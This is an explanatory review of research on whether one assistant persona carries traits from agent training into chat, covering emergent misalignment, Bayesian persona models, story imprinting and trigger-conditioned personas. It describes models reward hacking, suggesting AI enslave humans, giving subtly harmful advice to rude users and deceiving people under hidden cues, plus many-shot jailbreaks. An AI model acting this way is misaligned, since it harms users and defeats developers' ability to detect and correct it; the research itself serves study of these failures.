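# Whether One Assistant Character Carries Traits from Agent Training into Chat

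## The settings a model is trained in and the character it plays

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers train one such model for several kinds of use, or settings: conversation with a person, extended reasoning on a hard problem, and agent work, in which the model uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser over many steps. These settings overlap in practice, since a coding agent reasons at length before it acts and a chat product may search the web during a conversation.

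Users meet what looks like the same character in every setting, with the same name, manner and professed values. Developers train the model for different things in each setting, but all of that training changes the same weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many inputs, such as persistence, flattery or cheating. A disposition that training on coding tasks strengthens may or may not appear when the same model talks with someone about a divorce. This depends partly on what the model learns from each kind of training, and partly on whether it has a single character, shared across settings, that the training can change.

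### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

A network is first pre-trained on an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. At every position in the text, it assigns probabilities to the next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network is thus a conditional distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ), which pre-training fits to the text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It will write the second half of a recipe if given the first, but it may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

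Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with finished responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, a scorer gives each one a numerical score, and the optimiser makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. RL can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. The scoring criteria vary with the training setting.

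Conversation rarely has a right answer to check, so the score comes from a judgement. People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network to predict which reply people will prefer. That network then scores the model's replies. Another language model can also do the judging. Each score typically covers a single reply, given the conversation so far.

To train reasoning, developers use problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes a long chain of thought and then an answer, and in the simplest version the reward depends only on the answer. Training still makes the model more likely to use whatever style of reasoning tends to come before correct answers.

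In agent training, the score is much further removed from each individual action. In a typical task, the model has to fix a fault in a code base. It runs commands, reads the output, edits files and tries again, sometimes for hundreds of steps, and then a program runs a set of tests. The whole sequence gets one score. Training makes retrying after a failure, or reading a file that looked irrelevant at the time, more probable if the attempts that include it tend to pass. In the same way, it can reinforce tricks that pass the tests without fixing the fault, which researchers call reward hacking.

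### The model and the character it voices

Theorists in the 2010s mostly pictured advanced AI as an agent with a goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. Language models fit none of these descriptions well. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, which compares a network trained purely on prediction to a law of physics. The same law applies to rocks and to agents with opposed values, and it has none of those agents' goals. janus called the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A base model can write both sides of a quarrel, so it would be a mistake to attribute either side's goals to the network.

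*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) supports this idea with a small experiment. Andreas generated 10,000 encyclopedia articles, each containing ten propositions, from three kinds of author: the first believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He then trained a small network to predict the text, with no labels for author type. Of the articles sampled from the network, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple linear classifier applied to the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it wrote as that kind of author 89% of the time.

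This is a toy setting in which authors only list facts, but it shows that prediction alone can lead a network to represent who is speaking, and that the representation then controls what comes next. Andreas also cites a less artificial case, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Forcing that unit high or low made the generated reviews favourable or hostile.

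Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the same thinking to chatbots. A hidden prompt describes a helpful dialogue agent, and the model continues the text as someone who fits the description would. They think of the character as a range of possible speakers that narrows as the conversation goes on, and they warn against imagining an actor who has studied one part in advance. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the user gives up and asks the chatbot what the object was. If the user then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. In their view, a user can also push the character somewhere the designers did not intend.

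Post-training is meant to narrow the range in advance. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how this works. The model receives a transcript with two labelled speakers, a User and an Assistant. The program places the person's words in the User's turn, and the model writes what follows the Assistant's label. Even a base model makes a rudimentary chatbot in this format; one early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. Post-training then adjusts the weights until the Assistant's turns read as the developer wants.

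A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model can represent and speak as. The Assistant is the persona that post-training makes the default speaker. The model is the network that produces the Assistant and can still produce other personas, such as a rude sea captain in a story. A habit of flattery might belong to the Assistant, in which case the sea captain should not have it, or it might belong to the network and appear whichever persona is speaking. Agent products commonly keep the transcript format and insert tool output between the Assistant's turns. The model's text therefore has the same label in a debugging session as in a chat, but this does not guarantee that the character is the same in both.

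The early writers had base models in mind, and their view is harder to apply to models trained with RL. *Simulators* observes that a network never generates text during pre-training, so it has no direct incentive to influence what it will read next. Agentic training creates that incentive, because the model's own commands determine what it reads next and its score depends on where they lead. janus also noted that the trained network and the agent tend to be the same thing in systems built by RL, whereas the simulator view treats them as separate in language models. Marks and colleagues think this view still largely holds after post-training, but are unsure how complete it is.

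### The insecure-code experiment

Researchers began studying the spread of traits between settings experimentally in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code. *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The dataset held 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. Importantly, the user never asks for insecure code and the answer never warns about it, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers.

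The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Eight open-ended questions became the standard test, including how to make a quick buck, what to do when bored, and what the model would ask for if it had one wish. According to Nature Asia's press notice *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a specific set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. It suggested that AI should enslave humans and sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% rate does not show how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

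Two controls strengthen this result. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so practice at coding is not the cause. The other control was an "educational" dataset, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes as having the same insecure answers as the original, but with requests that give a legitimate reason for wanting vulnerable code, such as testing a security scanner. Models trained on it passed the standard questions. The same code affected conversation differently when the request made it an honest thing to write, as one would expect if the model learns something about the kind of speaker who would give the answer, though Giordani draws a different conclusion.

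The educational control produced more misalignment than it first appeared to. Dubiński and colleagues later found significant misalignment in a GPT-4.1 model trained on that dataset when their test questions also mentioned an educational purpose.

Other groups have repeated the main comparison. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, ran it on four model families. They collected 30 answers to each of the eight questions and used GPT-4o to grade them from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

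| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code lowered the score in every family. In the two Qwen models, from Alibaba, secure code also lowered it, by 11 points in one and about 5 in the other. Roughly a third of Qwen3's drop may therefore come from this kind of fine-tuning, whatever the code contains. The effect also varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it on GPT-4o, where the rate of misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 on a general alignment test. It also cites an earlier finding of no effect in the smaller Qwen3-32B. Among the models it tested, those that began better aligned lost more alignment.

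The results above come from supervised fine-tuning on written answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on a score alone has the same effect. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using RL with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance, and misalignment grew as training went on. A score carries much less information than an example answer, so they infer that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Under RL, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, while GPT-4o showed no such gap under supervised fine-tuning. The researchers guess that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own attempts,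 so results from supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to RL.

Both experiments show bad behaviour spreading from one kind of request to another. Neither involved tools or multi-step tasks, and the test conversations were mostly one question long, so the experiments are quite different from agentic training and long conversations.

### What chat users have at stake

Suppose a developer scores conversation one reply at a time. This "myopic" objective doesn't reward the Assistant for where the user ends up twenty turns later, so taken alone it seems to give the model no reason to steer the user. But the same weights have also been through agentic training, where success comes at the end of a long series of actions and giving up early usually earns no reward. If the persistence rewarded there becomes part of the Assistant, it could carry over into conversation, where the obstacle may be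 a person who disagrees, hesitates or wants to log off. Emergent misalignment makes it plausible that some traits spread from one setting to another, but it isn't evidence about persistence, which is useful in agentic tasks and doesn't resemble malice.

The worry depends on three claims:

1. The settings share a character. The model represents and speaks as the same persona when it debugs, when it reasons and when it chats.
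2. Training in one setting changes that character, and does more than add a skill or a habit that only similar prompts call up.
3. The change shows in another setting, in behaviour that a user could run into.

The claims that the settings share a character, that agentic training changes it, and that the character carries the change into chat each need their own evidence, because one can be true while another is false. The settings might share a character that coding rewards don't change, if the model only learns to code better from them. Agentic training might change the character, but later chat training might hide the change in conversation. Behaviour might also spread from code to chat without involving a character, and an observer who saw only the behaviour in code and in chat couldn't tell whether it had.

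Betley and colleagues' main result covers what went into training and what came out in conversation. Giordani accepts both observations but denies that a new character has emerged. He argues that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training, so the base model's behaviour returns. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the model's internals and altering the supposed character directly, to find out how much of the change in behaviour happens through that character, which statisticians call mediation.

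There are three competing views of how training in one setting affects behavior in others. The shared-character view, which the persona selection model spells out, is that every setting draws on the same Assistant character, so training in any setting changes it. A second view is that the model learns different personas for different cues, so a trait from agent training appears mostly with prompts that resemble agent work. A third view is that training changes behavior in conversation without acting through a persona, either by shifting machinery that all the settings use or by eroding earlier safety training.

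## The case for one Assistant character in every setting

In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, treat every training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. For an example that pairs an input x with a response y, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the pair should then make the Assistant more like that sort of character, including in situations unrelated to x.

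### A training example as evidence

Marks and colleagues describe the idea in terms of probability. Pre-training leaves a network with a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses under which the response was likely and lowers the weight of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a character after the example is proportional to its probability before the example multiplied by the chance that such a character would respond that way.

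An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the Assistant can only be a careful professional, a careless worker or a malicious one. In one training example, the Assistant cheats on a coding task without being asked, and in another it does the same after the user has permitted it.

| Character | Before training | Chance of cheating unasked | After that example | Chance of the act if permitted | After that example |
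|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Careless worker | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Malicious worker | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The malicious worker has a starting probability of 0.02 and a 0.60 chance of cheating unasked, which multiply to 0.012. The corresponding products are 0.009 for the careful professional and 0.008 for the careless worker. The three add up to 0.029, and 0.012 divided by 0.029 is about 0.41. A single example of unasked cheating has made malice about twenty times as probable, because a careful professional would so rarely do this. With permission, all three characters would probably cheat, so an example barely changes the probabilities.

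Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. Developers try to exploit this difference through inoculation prompting, in which they add to the training prompts an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour.

The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. When Marks and colleagues posted their essay on the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter objected that they could have explained the opposite finding just as well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code don't know how to write secure code, so the model should have inferred incompetence, not malice. In the invented example, if the careless worker were as likely as the malicious one to produce the response, at 0.60, training would have made the Assistant mostly careless,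 with probabilities of 0.13 for the careful professional, 0.70 for the careless worker and 0.17 for the malicious one.

One of the essay's authors replied that the code in the insecure-code dataset doesn't look like ordinary sloppiness, because the answers insert vulnerabilities for no apparent reason. The commenter disagreed, saying that inexperienced developers write code with similar vulnerabilities every day. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states. The commenter admitted that this result was harder to explain away, but still wanted to see predictions made in advance.

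The calculation is useful for predicting that unasked cheating raises the probability of malice and that permission should prevent the increase, but its exact numbers shouldn't be taken literally. A second example of unasked cheating would raise the probability of malice from 0.41 to 0.89, and thousands would make malice virtually certain. Yet after 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the selected questions only about 20% of the time. This doesn't refute the model, because a malicious character might hide its malice in most conversations. But Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version, in which fine-tuning only conditions a predictive model on new evidence, is somewhat too strong.

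So far the example has concerned only the character who writes code. Let s be the probability that the same character speaks in chat, and suppose that otherwise the chat speaker is a separate draw from the original distribution. After one example of unasked cheating, the probability of a malicious speaker in chat is

s × 0.41 + (1 − s) × 0.02.

If the character is certainly the same, the whole shift carries over to chat and the probability is 0.41. If the characters are separate, the probability stays at 0.02, however badly the coding character behaves. When s is one half, it is about 0.22. The cheating doesn't provide evidence about s, because it was equally likely whether or not the two settings share a character. Researchers can learn about s only by observing both settings or examining the network's internals.

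### One persona or a range of them

The persona selection model doesn't require s to be 1. Marks and colleagues decline to claim that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona across contexts. Post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and the prompt narrows it further. They use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which the user fills the prompt with invented exchanges where the Assistant goes along with harmful requests. These exchanges are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything, so it complies with the next request too.

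Two hundred steps of terminal output are also context, and they could bring out a different version of the Assistant than a question about a divorce would. The shared-character view therefore needs the further claim that switching between agent work and conversation changes the Assistant much less than training changes it in both settings.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. On this definition, a persona needs consistent values but can behave differently in different situations. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one person, because their character and the situation together predict what they write. In the same way, a terse coding agent and a warm conversationalist could be one Assistant. Evidence against a shared character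 would have to show a difference in values and not only in tone, such as an Assistant that is scrupulously honest with users but routinely misreports its test results.

The same work raises the possibility that post-training assembles the Assistant from parts of many speakers' personas. If so, the way it behaves when coding might come largely from programmers, and the way it treats people who want advice might come from people who give advice. These parts might not share the same values.

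### Why training would reuse a character

Agentic behaviour can arise without a persona. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL, with no human text to learn a character from. But they give several reasons to expect something different when RL starts from a language model.

The main reason to expect one Assistant character in every setting is that personas already give the network a way to produce goal-directed behaviour. Pre-training text is full of people pursuing aims in varied circumstances, and a network that predicts this text well needs a general way to infer a person's next action from their beliefs and goals. Post-training can give this mechanism new beliefs and goals, which is much easier than building a separate source of agency.

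The post-training data also suit a persona. Nearly all episodes have the form of a dialogue between a User and an Assistant, and developers reward behaviour that a knowledgeable, helpful person could plausibly show. But no character in the pre-training text knows the syntax Claude uses to call its tools, so Marks and colleagues suppose that the network learns that the Assistant knows it. They expect personas to fit less well if developers train models on tasks far from human experience, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. Repairing a code base is much closer to human experience, since programmers have written plenty about it.

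Finally, they think training tends to adapt existing mechanisms. They compare this to how evolution turned the bones of the vertebrate forelimb into wings, flippers and arms rather than building new ones. This argument is stronger if post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, and they cite evidence on both sides. Language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training text, but small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seem to acquire new abilities.

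All of this supports the conclusion that networks reuse persona machinery, which is weaker than the conclusion that they reuse one persona. In the forelimb analogy, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper share an ancestor but do quite different things. Similarly, a network could use the same machinery to build a coding character and a separate chat character. The case for a single character needs evidence that training tends to produce a general change rather than one confined to the training material.

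### General and narrow solutions

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, published in February 2026, Soligo and colleagues directly examined whether fine-tuning favors general solutions over narrow ones. A model trained on harmful advice in one field could learn to give harmful advice only in that field, or it could become harmful in general. Both solutions fit the examples, but ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general one.

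To obtain the narrow solution, the researchers added a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term to the training loss, which penalised the fine-tuned model when its probabilities departed from the original model's outside the target field. This worked, which shows that a network can represent the narrow solution. However, the general solution reached a lower loss on the training examples and was more robust to perturbation. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of pre-training text, which suggests that it corresponds to a distinction the network already used. Different harmful datasets led to the same internal direction for general misalignment.

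Soligo and colleagues also report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. This somewhat supports the LessWrong objection, since people didn't expect the result even though the explanation seems natural in hindsight.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for narrow solutions in another way, by varying the learning schedule for a single narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data at least as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Untested schedules might still produce such a run, but the result is consistent with the finding that the narrow solution takes special effort.

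The relation between learning a trait and spreading it is regular enough to plot. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice or on flattery. They measured how often each trait appeared on the training topic (p_in) and on another topic (p_out), and found approximately

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

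Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, α is a constant, and the slope β measures how quickly the trait grows on the other topic as it grows on the training topic. When the researchers trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, one line accounted for 97% of the variance across all five models. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Adjusting these settings to reduce the spread will therefore mostly weaken the trait on both topics.

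The line does not hold equally well in every case, however. When Mukherjee and colleagues used four models to predict the fifth, the fit was good for flattery (a median R² of 0.94) but weaker for unsafe advice (0.67). Updating only the last three layers of the network also lowered the slope for unsafe advice. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, it fell to 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they updated only the first three. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the trait was about as common on new topics as on the training topic, as if one speaker had the same habit on every subject.

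These experiments show that training makes general changes more easily than narrow ones, but the new situations they tested were usually just new topics, with a user still asking and an Assistant still answering. They don't show that a change learned in a terminal carries over to a conversation. A general change in behaviour could also come from shared mechanisms other than a character.

### Which characters pass on their traits

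Stories are a larger change of format. *Story Imprinting* (2026), by Jorio Cocola and colleagues, describes experiments in which researchers train a model to write third-person fiction about humans and then check whether the Assistant has changed.

In one experiment, the researchers generated 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In some stories, the person seeking help starts insulting the helper partway through, and the helper stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write such stories on request. A second language model then played the user in ordinary conversations with the fine-tuned model on topics the stories hadn't covered, including medicine, finance and home safety.

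In one version of the dataset, only 100 of the 6,000 stories were sabotage stories. After training on this version, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults. The pattern also appeared in Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model. However, that model gave some harmful advice to rude users even before training, apparently because it treated the insult as a reason to abandon its earlier safe advice.

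Preferences carried over too. In another set of stories, the helper always gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints through body language that they enjoy or dislike the work. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, Kimi-K2.6 picked the spreadsheet 66% of the time after training on helpers who enjoyed spreadsheets, 16% after training on helpers who disliked them, and 43% after training on neutral stories. The same training shifted its choices between logic puzzles and comforting films or novels, which the stories never mentioned. Copying phrases would not explain this, since the characters never state the preference.

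The researchers then tested which of two kinds of character the Assistant would take after. One dataset contained 4,000 stories about helpful, polite characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. These quirks are arbitrary, so the one the Assistant adopts shows which kind of character it has taken after. The researchers also swapped the quirks, in case bees were easier to learn than crows.

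| Comparison | Quirk of the helpful adviser | Quirk of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is dismissive and unhelpful | about 50% | about 10% |
| Rival is polite but seeks help | about 30% | about 20% |

The Assistant took more from the character who resembled it, which the researchers call an affinity effect. But the other characters' quirks had not disappeared. When a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of the transcript) told the model to be dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became the more common one. Another rival was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As the researchers added these features to the prompt one at a time, that rival's quirk tended to become more common.

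Incidental resemblances also affected which quirks the Assistant picked up. When stories differed only in the university named on the helper's mug or diploma, the Assistant showed the quirk of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and the quirk of helpers from other universities 21.7% of the time. Whether a character was human or an AI seemed to matter less, since in preliminary trials quirks transferred no better from stories about AIs than from stories about humans.

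These findings support the idea that the Assistant shares representations with other characters, but the researchers who reported them think they complicate the persona selection model. A story about two people gives no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and pre-training text doesn't contain a recognisable type of person who responds to the word "don't" with facts about bees. The researchers suggest a more mechanical explanation, in which the network learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in a certain internal state. If a chat produces a similar enough state, the behaviour appears there too. The character's earlier conduct is part of that state, which is why a helpful Assistant mostly picks up the habits of helpful people.

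The stories were synthetic, and in most of the experiments they were the only training data. When the researchers mixed them with text resembling pre-training data, transfer in a base model was substantially weaker. Characters with different dispositions may also have differed in unintended ways, although this is less of a problem for the university experiment.

### If the agent and the chat speaker only partly match

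The coding agent and the chat speaker have the same label in the transcript, and usually the same courtesy and professed values. But the agent mostly reads machine output and acts on it, while the chat speaker advises a person. If affinity works between settings as it does between stories and chat, a trait from agent training should appear in chat, but more weakly.

The table roughly suggests that temperament matters more than role. A polite character in the wrong role passed on its quirk two-thirds as often as the helper did, while a dismissive one did so only a fifth as often. The difference between agent work and chat looks more like one of role, which would favour substantial transfer. However, these rates come from contests between rival quirks, so they don't predict how often a trait taught by only one kind of training would transfer. Chat training might reinforce an opposing habit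 or leave the trait unopposed.

If the character in chat only partly resembled the agent, the trait would also be harder to find. A test that used only small talk would miss a habit from agent work that is rare in ordinary conversation but becomes common when a user asks for a plan, pastes in an error log or otherwise makes the character more like the agent.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific account of partial sharing, in which a default persona, the one a model adopts without special instructions, underlies the local personas that particular prompts call up. Training that changes the default should affect behavior widely, while the effects of training that changes a local persona should mostly stay within that persona. In one of the paper's motivating cases, OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona prompt and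 found its chatbot mentioning goblins under other prompts too.

To test the proposal, they taught two small models four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, flattery and reward hacking on coding tasks. They trained each model on each behaviour separately with 15 system prompts, giving 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average internal state from its default. Afterwards they measured narrowness, which is the strength of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average strength under other prompts. Prompts that moved the model further from its default tended to produce narrower learning, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

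Correlation alone could reflect some other property of unusual prompts, so Zhao and colleagues also moved a prompt closer to the default. They first trained a model with a "playful" prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would with no prompt, then taught it a new behaviour under the playful prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblin mentions. Moving the playful prompt towards other personas, such as an angel or an amnesiac, broadened the spread less than moving it towards the default.

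This suggests that the prompt used in agent training matters a great deal. Training an agent under the plain Assistant format would change the default persona, so the agent should carry more into conversation than one trained under a long, specialised prompt. But Zhao and colleagues varied system prompts on single requests and didn't compare conversation with multi-step tool use, so their results don't show how far a terminal session moves a large production model from its default.

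### How much of the behaviour the character explains

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant persona is an important part of how current AI assistants behave. They are less sure that it explains everything, or that it will explain as much after heavier post-training. On one extreme view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when that is useful. They illustrate this view with a shoggoth, a many-tentacled creature, wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. They also consider intermediate positions, including one in which a simple mechanism chooses between personas.

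Some of Marks and colleagues' own observations conflict with both the idea that the network only predicts text and the idea that the Assistant's traits affect only the Assistant's turns. In one test, a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a coin flip between a task it prefers, working out a probability with dice, and one it strongly disfavors, planning to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result. Although the model was completing the user's words, it continued with the outcome for the preferred task 88% of the time and the outcome for the other task 1% of the time. The base model usually gave each outcome of such flips a probability near 50%. The network may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the result decides between these explanations.

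Longer agentic training makes the second doubt more pressing. A reader on LessWrong compared the persona selection model with *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future in which training for agency gradually distorts an honest, helpful identity. For example, an honest assistant comes to accept convenient falsehoods because they help it finish its tasks. In the discussion that followed, one of Marks and colleagues asked whether this meant that a descendant of the Assistant would survive but no longer resemble any persona in the pre-training text.

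The persona selection model usually implies both that traits cross between settings and that developers can predict those traits by asking what sort of person would behave as the Assistant does in training. If agentic training distorted the Assistant beyond recognition and the same Assistant still spoke in chat, traits would continue to cross, but that question would no longer tell developers which traits to expect. Marks and colleagues say that the persona selection model did not become an intuitively worse guide during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training considerably, though they offer this as an impression rather than a measurement.

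### Where the rival views disagree

The shared-character view makes several predictions that someone who favours one of the alternatives would reject or have to explain differently:

- **Traits appear without reminders.** A disposition from agent training should show up in conversations that contain no code, tools or task instructions. The view that characters are tied to cues predicts that it would be rare there.
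- **Permission changes what spreads.** The same response should affect conversation less when the training request made it acceptable. If training simply wears away earlier safety training, the wording of the request should matter only through its effect on that wear.
- **Related traits arrive together.** Training on one trait should also bring others that tend to accompany it in people, whether they are good or bad. A return to the base model's habits would give no particular reason to expect nineteenth-century opinions from a model that has learned old names for birds.
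- **The trait belongs to the speaker.** The sea captain should stay rude even when the Assistant has learned to flatter, though leakage of the kind that the coin-flip test may reveal would make this harder to see.
- **The effect passes through the character.** Reversing the change in the network's internal representation of the Assistant should remove much of the trait from both agent work and chat. If the trait spreads by another route, it should survive that intervention.

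## The case for characters tied to their settings

A model could instead learn several characters and the cues for playing each one, so that a trait from agent training mostly stays in agent work. The best evidence comes from experiments that train a model on bad behaviour in one context and good behaviour in another. Such training is also closer to how developers train real assistants.

### One chat reply changes the calculation

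The earlier example of a careful, a careless and a malicious worker could not show whether one character governs both code and chat, because all its evidence came from code. A single chat example is enough to provide some evidence. Suppose again that the chance of one character governing both settings starts at 0.5, but training now includes one case of unasked cheating in code and one kind, honest reply in chat.

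| Character | Before training | Chance of cheating unasked | Chance of the kind reply | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0081 |
| Careless worker | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.0048 |
| Malicious worker | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.0012 |

If one character produced both examples, their joint probability is the sum of the last column, 0.0141. If two separate characters produced them, it is the overall probability of cheating, 0.029, times the overall probability of a kind reply, 0.86, or about 0.0249. The probability of a shared character is therefore

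0.0141 / (0.0141 + 0.0249) ≈ 0.36.

The probability falls because none of the three characters is likely to both cheat and be kind. The careful professional rarely cheats, and the malicious worker is rarely kind. A second pair of such examples lowers the probability to 0.07, and a third to less than 0.01. After the first pair, the probability that the speaker is malicious is already about 0.30 in code but only 0.03 in chat. Without the chat reply, the probability in chat was 0.22.

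This only works if some of the characters are more likely than others to give the chat reply. If all three were equally likely to give it, as they might be when asked about boiling eggs, the probability of a shared character would stay at 0.5. Chat training full of kind replies should therefore help confine malice to code, but it does not help confine a trait that makes no difference to the replies in the chat data.

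The network must also be able to distinguish the settings, which real post-training data make easy. Dubiński and colleagues point out that different internal teams and outside suppliers contribute the datasets, often in different formats. They suggest that fine-tuning can fit bad examples either by shifting the model's behaviour everywhere or by tying new behaviour to features of the prompt. Good examples from other settings work against the general shift, because it would make the model fit them less well. They have much the same effect as the penalty that Soligo and colleagues had to add to get a narrow solution.

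### Poisoned fish and Python strings

Dubiński and colleagues tested what happens when good and bad training examples are nearly alike. They generated 3,000 dangerous recipes for fish or seafood, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes with 10%, 20% or 30% fish recipes. Then they asked the eight standard questions, on topics such as wishes and boredom, each in an ordinary version and one that mentioned fish or the sea.

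With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to someone who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, although GPT-4o does much worse on this test after training on insecure code alone. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less well. Even with 10% fish recipes, it gave some misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions, and it gave more of them as the share of poisoned recipes rose.

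The same team next mixed the insecure-code dataset with ordinary helpful chat. Their cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The prompt mentions neither security nor harm, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under it. The table shows average rates over the eight questions.

| Model | No system prompt, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Python-string prompt, 20% insecure code | Python-string prompt, 90% insecure code |
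|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code would have seemed almost entirely normal to a developer who tested it only on the ordinary questions. But when the cue was present, it gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived people on subjects unrelated to code. An isolated coding habit wouldn't explain this behavior, which is why Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" alongside unconditional changes.

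Several other coding cues raised the rate. One placed the question inside the code of a small web application, and another only added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The note had a more moderate effect, but people do tell chatbots such things. The pattern also held for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, when the researchers mixed chat with insecure code or with bad advice about computer security. With the bad advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

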